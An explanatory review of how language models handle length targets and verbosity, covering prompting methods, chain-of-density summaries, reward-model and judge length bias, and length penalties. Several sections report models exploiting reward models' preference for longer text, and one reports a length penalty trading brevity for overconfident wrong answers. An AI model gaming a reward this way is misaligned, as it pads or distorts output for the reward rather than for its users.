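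Models that reason before answering can get around some of this. Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it wrote a draft, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This helped with short targets but failed with long ones.

### Methods that improve accuracy

The simplest method is to restate the limit at the point where the model starts writing. Retkowski and Waibel wrote the first sentence of Llama 3's reply, which repeated the instruction, and let the model continue. With a 50-word target, the average miss fell from 6.4 to 3.5 words. The share of summaries within 10 percent of the target rose only from 76 to 80 percent, so the main benefit was preventing the occasional very long summary. Ordinary chat windows usually don't let users start the model's reply, but anyone can put the number early in a short, direct request.

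Another simple option is to request a different length from the one wanted. When Retkowski and Waibel wanted 200-word summaries from Llama 3, they asked for 250 words, which raised the share of summaries within 10 percent of the target from 27 to 50 percent. But when they wanted 100 words and asked for 113, the share fell from 84 to 62 percent, because the model was already accurate at that length. The correction has to match the particular model's errors at each length.

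A more general method is to generate several drafts, count the words in each and keep the one closest to the requested length. With three drafts, the share of Llama 3's summaries within 10 percent of 200 words rose from 29 to 53 percent, and with eight it reached 74 percent. If the drafts' errors had been independent, those shares would have been 64 and 93 percent. Drafts of the same document evidently tend to miss in the same direction, so choosing among them works poorly for a model that nearly always writes too much.

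Counting and revising works better in that case. A program counts the words and, if the summary is more than 10 percent off the target, sends it back with the source and a request to fix the length. One revision raised Llama 3's success rate at 200 words from 28 to 57 percent, and five raised it to 93 percent. At 100 words, one revision raised it from 84 to 99 percent. With three candidates per revision, the rate at 200 words reached 88 percent after one round. The corrections didn't noticeably harm quality: when Retkowski and Waibel had GPT-4o compare revised summaries with the originals, it chose the revised ones 51 percent of the time.

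When a summary exceeded the limit, the program in the essay-scoring study asked again with a target 20 percent lower than the last one. With a limit of 512 tokens, the target would drop to 410, then 328, and so on until the summary fit. This method is sure to shorten the summary only if the model responds to the lower target, and it may cut more than necessary.

A program can also supply the count while the model is writing. Xiao and colleagues paused the model after each sentence and inserted the current length into the text. On summaries of government reports, with targets from 100 to 400 words, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B then missed the target by an average of 21 words, down from 61. Quality ratings by another model barely changed.

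Xie and Lee had the model write a descending number before every word, so a 50-word text starts with "50", the first word, "49" and the second word. A program deletes the numbers afterwards. For passages of 1 to 1,000 words, the share of GPT-4.1's texts that matched the requested length exactly rose from 2 to 94 percent. On news summaries, Qwen3-8B's exact matches rose from 46 to 81 percent, but a score for overlap with the human summary fell from 0.177 to 0.129. GPT-4.1's score fell much less on that task, but its answers to general questions got noticeably worse. Having it write a free draft before the counted version recovered much of the loss.

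Finally, developers can train a model on length targets. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. Suppose people preferred a 180-word answer to a 120-word one. The researchers would make two new training examples from this pair:

- With a limit of 190 words, both answers fit, so the 180-word answer still wins.
- With a limit of, say, 150 words, the 180-word answer is too long, so the 120-word answer wins.

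If people had preferred the shorter answer, it would win in both examples. Preference training on such pairs teaches the model to put a stated limit ahead of its usual preferences. Yuan and colleagues report that the Llama models they trained this way broke limits less often than existing models. Only people who can retrain the model can use this method, but anyone can count the words and ask for a revision.

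### A 100-word target corrected by an outside count

Suppose an editor wants a 100-word summary and will accept anything from 90 to 110 words. The model returns 112. The editor checks the count with a word processor and tells the model that the summary has 112 words and needs to lose 12. One sentence reads: "The library, which closed in March because of storm damage to the roof, now expects to open its doors to the public again in September." The model changes it to: "The library, which storm damage closed in March, expects to reopen in September."

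The sentence has gone from 25 words to 13, which brings the summary to exactly 100. It has lost only the fact that the damage was to the roof. In practice, the model may also change other sentences and return 86 words, or 107. The editor has to count again, stop if the result is in range, and otherwise send the new number back. If the editor tells the model how many words to remove, the model doesn't have to count the draft.

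The editor should also use the same word counter throughout. A program that splits text at spaces counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, while the one Retkowski and Waibel used counts it as four. The difference rarely matters with a 10 percent margin, but it can decide whether a summary passes a test that requires an exact word count.

### Adding facts without adding words

Length instructions can also make room for more content. *From Sparse to Dense* (2023), by Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (not the Adams of the Lego experiments), introduced a prompt called "chain of density". It asks GPT-4 to write a vague summary of about 80 words and then repeat two steps. The model first picks one to three entities, such as people, places or organisations, that are in the article but missing from the summary. It then rewrites the summary at the same length to include them, keeping everything already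 there, which requires merging ideas and removing empty phrases.

The researchers ran the prompt on 100 news articles. The table gives averages, with punctuation marks counted as tokens.

| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Entities per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 |
| Second | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 |
| Third | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 |
| Fourth | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 |
| Fifth | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 |
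| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 |
| Human | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 |

The number of entities nearly doubled while the length stayed almost the same. Comparing against the first version overstates the method's benefit, because the prompt told GPT-4 to pad that version. The ordinary summary is a fairer baseline, and the fifth version still had 42 percent more entities than the ordinary summary in about the same space. A model can therefore add missing information to a draft without lengthening it, if the request fixes the length and the draft contains wording that can be condensed.

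A summary can hold only so much. Four of the researchers each picked their favourite version of the summary for every article. The second version got the most votes, at 31 percent, and the fifth got 16 percent, although the researchers often disagreed. In one of the less popular rewrites, about a French television network, GPT-4 compressed a full sentence about the attack into the phrase "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot", which is a few words shorter but harder to follow.

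## Why training and evaluation can favour longer text

A common explanation for why models lengthen drafts is that the people and judge models who rate outputs tend to choose longer ones, so preference training teaches models to write more. The evidence for this is strong for answers to questions but much weaker for revisions, where models often cut the draft.

### How a preference for length becomes longer text

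Preference training usually has three steps. First, people or a judge model compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give the chosen outputs higher scores than the rejected ones. Finally, they train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use the standard formula for turning scores into choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If two outputs have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

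P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose two revisions are equally good, but each extra word adds 0.01 to the reward. If one revision is 50 words longer, its reward is 0.5 higher, and raters will choose it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 percent of the time. If it is 200 words longer, they will choose it about 88 percent of the time.

Training can amplify this bias, even though the shorter revision still wins 38 percent of the comparisons at 50 words. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, with a penalty of strength β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the best possible model under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

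Suppose the model was equally likely to write either revision before training. In theory, training with β = 1 would make it write the longer one 62 percent of the time, as often as raters choose it. With β = 0.1, it would write the longer one about 148 times as often as the shorter one. Singhal's and Lamparth's teams used even smaller values, 0.04 and 0.02, which would favour the longer revision even more, although real training usually stops well short of this theoretical result.

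### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD used conversations in which a model deliberately wrote good and bad replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
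| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before preference training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted the outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, rewards hardly rose among outputs of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer outputs. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15 percent, which is still small.

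The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models learned a strong link between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble distinguishing the two answers in most pairs. When the models ranked a pair confidently, they usually scored the longer answer higher, whether the ranking was right or wrong.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. Judge models chose the resulting answers over the original model's 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Answers from ordinary preference training won 58, 58 and 63 percent of the time. A preference for long answers does not seem to fully explain these results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD,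 even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Training for length seems to have changed the content as well, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

Changing the data helped in one case, Stack, where the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. After training on the balanced data, the model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than before preference training, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward.

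### Length bias in people

It is hard to tell whether lawyers favour a document for its length or its quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer, and an "excellent" one was typically twice as long as an "intermediate" one. To separate length from quality, the researchers had the model write a longer version of the weaker document. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new version had about 1,500.

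Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the new ones. They chose the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the excellent document's original lead over 50 percent was associated with length, and it would win 57 percent of the time at equal length. The true figure could be quite different, partly because there were only 12 lawyers. The longer version of the weaker document may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had a good reason to choose it.

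Which document was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original pairs, lawyers chose the better document 64 percent of the time when the lengths differed by up to 337 words, and 66 percent when they differed by 962 or more. A constant reward of 0.01 per word is a useful simplification for showing how the bias works, but it doesn't describe these lawyers well, because it would have produced a much steeper rise.

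A reward model that ignores length completely may also be the wrong goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above vague short answers, and that users sometimes ask for detail. Length bias is only the part of the preference for longer text that quality doesn't explain.

### The length correction in AlpacaEval

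Developers also use judge models to compare finished systems, so a length bias in the judge can make a wordy system look better. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length could easily change the result. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 percent when they asked it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they asked it to be concise.

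Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For a model m, the baseline b and a request x, the probability that m wins is:

P = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
- ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the choice.
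- γₓ is the difficulty of the request, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

The tanh function levels off for large length differences, so the first extra sentences affect the prediction more than the last ones. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all requests. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

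For example, suppose that on one request the model and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.5. The total is 0.1, so the model's predicted chance of beating the baseline is 52 percent. Without the length term, that chance drops to 40 percent, so the model appeared slightly better only because it wrote more.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 percent when it was asked to be concise to 51.6 percent when it was asked for detail. The correction also helped models that wrote less. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 23.6 to 38.1 percent. The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

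The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that one model's corrected win rate could still vary between 23 and 29 percent depending on the requested length. Some of that variation may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

### Judge models in 2026

Recent judge models still tend to choose longer text, but it is difficult to tell how much of this is bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judge models compare the summaries. When the judges made a choice, they chose the longer summary 74 percent of the time. After the models revised their summaries until nearly all were within 10 percent of a target length, that figure fell to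 57 percent.

They conclude that most of the preference came from length. That's likely but not certain, because some models consistently wrote more than others. If those models also wrote better summaries, the longer summary would have won more often even with a judge that ignored length. Once every model wrote to the same target length, the longer summary would no longer have been more likely to come from a better model, so its advantage would have shrunk even with that judge.

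*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same medical question while allowing for which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But a longer medical answer may also cover more symptoms or warnings. Borisov and colleagues describe earlier work that similarly concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

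### Current reward models

Some newer reward models are biased against longer text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did so less often, so they sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

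But training with one of those five reward models still led to longer answers in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026). With ordinary preference training on chat requests, the average answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one test. Both results can be right. A correct solution to a school maths problem gains nothing from 300 more words, but an answer to an open question can always include another example or caveat, so a reward model that penalises padding in the maths solution may still reward detail in the open answer.

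*PIKA* (2025) presents evidence that length has only a mild effect on reward models. Across 5,000 requests with five candidate answers each, the preferred answers were on average 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The longest candidate won for 30.8 percent of requests, compared with about 20 percent if length didn't matter. Training can amplify even a mild preference for length.

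Training can also lengthen text when no rater prefers longer answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on whether its final answers were correct. Its incorrect answers got longer, while its correct ones stayed about the same length. The paper attributes this to the training method, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a longer wrong answer is penalised less.

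### Penalising length during training

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward R for each word, so that a text of ℓ words gets R − λℓ. Li and colleagues show that this often fails because the model can get a higher reward by writing something short and useless. If λ is 0.003, for example, the reward for a good 300-word answer falls from 0.8 to −0.1, while the reward for a useless 10-word answer falls only from 0.1 to 0.07.

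Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer grows:

new reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / average ℓ)

The average is over several answers to the same request, so the model isn't penalised when a request needs a long answer. With the paper's value of α = 0.33 and an average of 200 words, the good answer now gets 0.54 and the useless one 0.10. Being short helps only if the answer has some merit. With this method, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training. Its score on the chat test was 92.8, compared with 90.6 after ordinary training and 77.2 before any training.

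*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an earlier method, ODIN, which splits the reward model's output into a quality score and a length score and uses only the quality score for training.

A length penalty can shorten text and still do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter but also more confident, and it got more open trivia questions wrong. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to fix biases in preference training, and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. When revising text, a model biased towards confidence could delete a "probably" that the writer needed.

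Length penalties also reduce accuracy in models that reason before they answer. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Those penalties shortened the reasoning as well as the answer, so this result is weaker evidence that asking for a shorter draft would reduce accuracy.

### Do raters prefer longer revisions?

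This would explain longer revisions only if raters also prefer the longer version of a text they have already seen, or if a habit learned from answering questions carries over to editing. Some studies have tested the first possibility by having judge models compare a text with a padded version of it.

In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judge models compared 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no substance. Scores can range from −1, if the judge always chose the shorter version, to +1, if it always chose the longer one.

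| Judge model | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are close to zero and, with 50 pairs, may be due to chance. All five judges did well when the longer version was better, choosing a complete answer over a truncated copy at least 88 percent of the time.

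GPT-4o lengthened a short summary in nearly every trial of the summary experiments, but as a judge it showed no preference for padding. Preference training could still have caused the lengthening, because the reward model used to train GPT-4o may have scored text differently from GPT-4o itself. The additions may also have been real facts from the article, which GPT-4o would have good reason to prefer.

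Soumik also found that four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose with the same content. For most judges, this preference was much stronger than their preference for length. If a revision adds headings to an essay, a judge may choose the revision for its formatting, and anyone who measures only length will mistake this for length bias.

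Reward models can also favour padding in very short texts. In *What to Edit Next* (2026), a reward model that predicts which suggested image edits people will click scored a padded suggestion above the original in all ten pairs tested. When the researchers trained a language model on this reward alone, its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters on average, mostly through unnecessary modifiers. This shows the whole proposed process on a small scale, from a preference for padding to longer output, although the model was writing suggestions rather than revising drafts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models judging how well a passage answers a search query tended to rate short passages lower, even when a shortened passage kept the original meaning.

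People don't always prefer the longer version. In Huber and Niklaus's study, the two blind reviewers usually preferred the models' revisions, which were shorter than the originals on average. Comparing their ratings of the shortened essays and the lengthened short arguments would be a better test. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-4 added the most words when it criticised the passage first, and readers were less likely to find that version more fluent than the editor's.

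People may like a model's revision for reasons other than its length. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 experts in language technology rated GPT-3.5's revisions of passages as easier to understand and more exciting than the originals. The revised passages in the study also tended to have longer words and less varied vocabulary, so we can't tell from the ratings which change the experts liked.

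In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), repeated refinement made answers wordier, but the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40 percent of comparisons. This suggests that a model can keep adding text past the point where a judge prefers it, so the judge's preference can't be the only reason for the additions.

### Other reasons a model might add

Lengthening has at least four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different. One is a length reward. Another is that models learn to associate "improve" with adding, as Winter and colleagues' work on English suggests. Developers also usually train models on example requests with good responses before preference training. If many of those examples asked the model to "improve" a text and gave a longer version as the response, the model would learn to expand. Finally, a short draft may need more content.

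| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Preference training rewards length | Revisions get longer after preference training, whether the request says "edit" or "improve" |
| English links improvement with adding | "Improve" leads to more additions than "edit", even before preference training |
| In training examples, "improve" meant "expand" | Requests that resemble the examples lead to longer text, and models trained on different examples behave differently |
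| Short drafts lack content | Short drafts grow, long ones don't, and most additions are missing facts or explanations |

The shortening results are the hardest to explain by word associations alone. Given the same instruction to improve a text, Llama 3.1 shortened student essays but lengthened very short arguments, so the verb alone can't determine whether a revision is longer or shorter. The verb does have some effect, since GPT-4 lengthened the summary more often when asked to "improve" it than when asked to "edit" it.

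These results are weaker evidence against a length reward than they seem. Raters usually compare outputs with each other rather than with the user's draft, so a length reward makes revisions longer than they would otherwise be, but not necessarily longer than the draft. Suppose a model without such a reward would cut a 600-word essay to 400 words and leave an 80-word summary at 80. With the reward, it might still cut the essay, but only to 450 words, and lengthen the summary to 95.

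A reward for length is a weaker explanation when adding something barely lengthens the answer. In *More is More*, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually added a Lego brick instead of removing one, though either answer takes about the same number of words. Word associations or a habit of adding copied from people would explain this more easily.

The content explanation fits the shortening results best. It predicts that very short arguments will grow and long essays will shrink, and that a soup with five ingredients will gain some while one with 50 will lose some. It doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B lengthened ordinary messages by half when asked to make them sound professional, since the messages weren't obviously missing anything. Training examples could explain that if the professional messages in them were long. Differences in training examples could also explain why models given the same prompt differ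 so much, but so could differences in the reward models. Someone with access to a developer's training examples could check by comparing the length of each draft with that of its improved version.

Some developers of openly released models publish copies from each stage of training, which makes a more direct test possible. A researcher could ask each copy to "edit" and to "improve" the same short and long drafts. If lengthening appears only after preference training, the likely cause is a reward for length. If it appears one stage earlier, the likely cause is the training examples. If short drafts grow and long drafts shrink at every stage, the model is probably responding to the draft itself.

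## Whether lengthening is part of a general habit of verbosity

If models lengthen drafts because they are wordy in general, they should also be wordy when they answer questions. Verbosity would be a systematic behaviour if it recurred across tasks and prompt wordings, persisted when users asked for brevity, and added words that didn't help the reader. A model that pads only its coding answers has a narrower habit, and one that stops padding on request has a default that users can change. If the extra words help the reader, the model is being thorough rather than verbose.

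### Excess length across different kinds of question

The widest comparison of models is YapBench, by Borisov and colleagues, which measures how many characters longer an answer is than the shortest sufficient one. It reports results for 76 models, counting some twice, with reasoning on and off. Its 304 prompts are short, and none involves revision. In 60 of them the user gives the model almost nothing, such as "ok", "help" or a row of dots, so the best reply is a short acknowledgement or question. In another 126 the user asks for a single fact, and in the remaining 118 for one line of code or a single command.

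Each model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories. Scores ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI. A typical model wrote about 270 characters more than necessary, or roughly 45 words. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
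| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 450 | 43 | 936 | 476 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same overall score, but their verbosity differs by type of prompt. GPT-5 was the tersest model on single facts, where Grok wrote about 30 times as much extra text. On unclear prompts, GPT-5 wrote ten times as much extra text as Grok. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the ten tersest models in every category.

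The wordiest models show more sign of a general habit. GLM-4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite were among the ten wordiest models in all three categories, which would rarely happen if wordiness in one category were unrelated to wordiness in the others. A few models therefore seem to be wordy on every kind of question, while most are wordy on only some.

Verbosity rose between versions of some models and fell between versions of others. GLM-4.5 scored 1,427, GLM-4.6 scored 931 and GLM-4.7 scored only 66. Anthropic's Sonnet model went from 200 in version 3.5 to 285 in version 4.5, while its smaller Haiku model went from 401 to 333 between the same two generations. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21 and could easily be due to chance. The published results stop at the end of 2025, and newer models have since replaced most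 of those tested.

### When someone asks for brevity

The YapBench prompts don't ask for short answers, so they can't show whether a model would keep padding when told to be brief. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions from five datasets, all with correct answers of one to three words, and told the models in every prompt to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible". They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.

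By this measure, an average of 14 percent of answers across the datasets were verbose for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 26 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's share ranged from 15 to 50 percent across datasets. The threshold is strict. When a question asked who had run the fastest 40-yard dash in the NFL, the answer "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counted as verbose because it included the time. These models often wrote more than necessary, but the excess may have been small.

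Asking for brevity may work better on recent models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says a short instruction to be concise is effective, though it gives no measurements. By contrast, Llama 3's "brief" summaries were only slightly shorter than its usual ones. On this evidence, asking for brevity reduces verbosity but does not reliably remove it.

### Longer answers when a model is unsure

Zhang and colleagues call padding "verbosity compensation" because they think models pad when they are unsure of the answer, much as people hesitate. To test this, they measured uncertainty in three open models by perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probability to the words it wrote. For one closed model, they measured how much several answers to the same question differed. In all four models, uncertainty tended to be higher when answers were longer.

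They suggest that the padding starts with the first token. When a model is confident, the token that begins the right answer is much more probable than the others. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are closer together, and the model may pick a safer opening, such as repeating part of the question. That opening usually isn't a complete sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

When Gemini 1.5 Flash gave verbose answers that were at least partly wrong, it mostly repeated the question in one dataset but most often listed several possible answers in another. The form of padding seems to depend on the questions rather than follow one fixed style.

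Another result suggests that padding depends on the model as well as the question. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o redo every verbose answer from Mistral 7B, 16 percent of the final answers were verbose. If the two models' verbosity had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 15 percent. The overlap was larger for two other pairs of models, with about 11 percent of final answers verbose instead of the expected 7, so some questions probably lead any model to pad its answer.

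It isn't clear how much of this carries over to revision, because none of the revision experiments measured the model's uncertainty. A draft already supplies the facts, which leaves less room for uncertainty about them. But a request to "improve this" can create uncertainty about what the writer wants, and GPT-4 did add many hedges when it rewrote Wikipedia passages.

### Whether the extra words help anyone

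Borisov and colleagues treat everything beyond the shortest sufficient answer as unnecessary. That is easy to accept when Gemini 3 Flash responds to the prompt "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson, but harder when the prompt is "What is the largest desert in the world?" Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation, not heat. A reader who expected the Sahara would probably need the explanation to believe the answer. Borisov and colleagues settled on the shortest answers through internal review and didn't ask readers which of the extra sentences were useful.

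OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) has an example in which the shorter answer is mostly better. A user asks whether they can cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older GPT-5.5 Instant replied in about 180 words, with separate points on rain, wind and temperature. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol said in about 70 words that the cyclist should stay dry but would face a headwind and should bring a light layer. Whether the extra words are unnecessary depends on what the reader wants to do. The shorter answer left out a warning about high surf and rip currents, which someone who only wants to cycle there doesn't need but a swimmer would.

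### What shorter answers do to accuracy

Extra text gives a model more chances to be wrong. In one YapBench example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, and that one word would have been enough. But it added that Pluto is larger than Mercury, even though it gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 kilometres and Pluto's as 2,377.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, verbose answers were less accurate than concise ones in 63 of 70 combinations of model and dataset. On average, they contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording. The extra words can't have lowered this score directly, because it only measures how much of the correct answer appears. A likelier explanation is that hard questions led to answers that were both longer and worse. If so, making a model shorten a wrong answer would not correct it.

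Borisov and colleagues describe earlier work by Chiang and Lee on maths questions that could be answered from the prompt without calculation. Models wrote out long calculations anyway and often introduced errors. The extra text itself seems to have caused some of these errors.

Sometimes, however, a model uses its visible answer to work things out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a more concise model, shows it checking a student's algebra. The model first called the work correct and found the mistake only several lines later, when it put the student's solution back into the original equation. If it had stopped after the first sentence, its answer would have been wrong.

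A model that reasons before it answers can do this checking in its hidden reasoning and still reply briefly. YapBench doesn't count hidden reasoning, and for 9 of the 14 models listed with and without reasoning, turning it on changed the overall score by fewer than ten characters. But reasoning halved the excess length for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

Anthropic also distinguishes between Claude Opus 5's thinking and its visible answer. Developers can lower the model's "effort" setting to reduce how much it thinks, but this doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer. Anthropic advises that, for most tasks, a little thinking works better than none at a similar cost. Length penalties that shortened reasoning also reduced accuracy, so cutting the visible answer is probably safer than cutting the reasoning.

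OpenAI reports that its recent models have become both more concise and more accurate. It says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. In a later test on similar topics, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68 percent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The models differed in more than length, so these figures don't show that brevity improved accuracy.

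Part of the improvement could come simply from shorter length, because a shorter answer usually makes fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Then 33 percent of answers with 20 claims will contain an error, but only 18 percent of answers with 10 claims will. To get a 68 percent reduction this way, a model would have to drop about 14 of its 20 claims. Shorter answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

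### What developers intend and offer

Developers don't ask for padding in their own documents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft of its guidelines for model behaviour, lists response length among the behaviours OpenAI shapes. One default in that draft was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as the blogger thezvi records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Thoroughness and efficiency can conflict, so response length depends a lot on how training balances them. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that users and developers can override such defaults, sometimes through context alone.

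In the October 2025 version of its guidelines for models, OpenAI (2025) instructs them to avoid "excessive qualifications" when a question has a clear answer. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It approves of the reply "Yes, of course they should!" and rejects one that begins by calling the question complex.

Yet in two of that version's examples of good feedback on a user's text, the assistant suggests additions and no cuts. It says a short definition of the US electoral college is probably good for a quick explanation, then lists three things the definition could include. It also suggests adding a sensory detail to a haiku. OpenAI wrote these examples to discourage flattery, not to teach revision, and two examples can't show what its training data contained. But they do show how easily constructive feedback can become a suggestion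 to add something. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. It lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats as faults, and *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* advises people to avoid them as well. This discourages one common kind of padding but doesn't set a length.

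Developers who build on OpenAI's GPT-5 models can also set verbosity to low, medium (the default) or high. According to OpenAI, the setting influences the level of detail but doesn't impose a hard limit, and it is separate from the setting for reasoning effort. Developers can set a hard limit by capping the number of tokens, but this can cut off the output mid-sentence. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to state the length they want in the prompt.

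### A default length that changes with each version

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record repeated changes to response length. In March 2025, OpenAI described an updated GPT-4o as "slightly more concise". In June 2025, it withdrew an o4-mini update meant to improve response length. The update had been out for less than a week, and OpenAI withdrew it after its monitoring tools detected more content flags. This suggests that retraining a model to change the length of its responses can also change other behaviour.

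OpenAI then promised less verbosity with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that the model used about 30 percent fewer words, though Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* adds that this applied "in certain scenarios". Later that month, OpenAI updated the model again to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". By August, OpenAI was using the same model's answer about the cycle ride as its example of too much detail.

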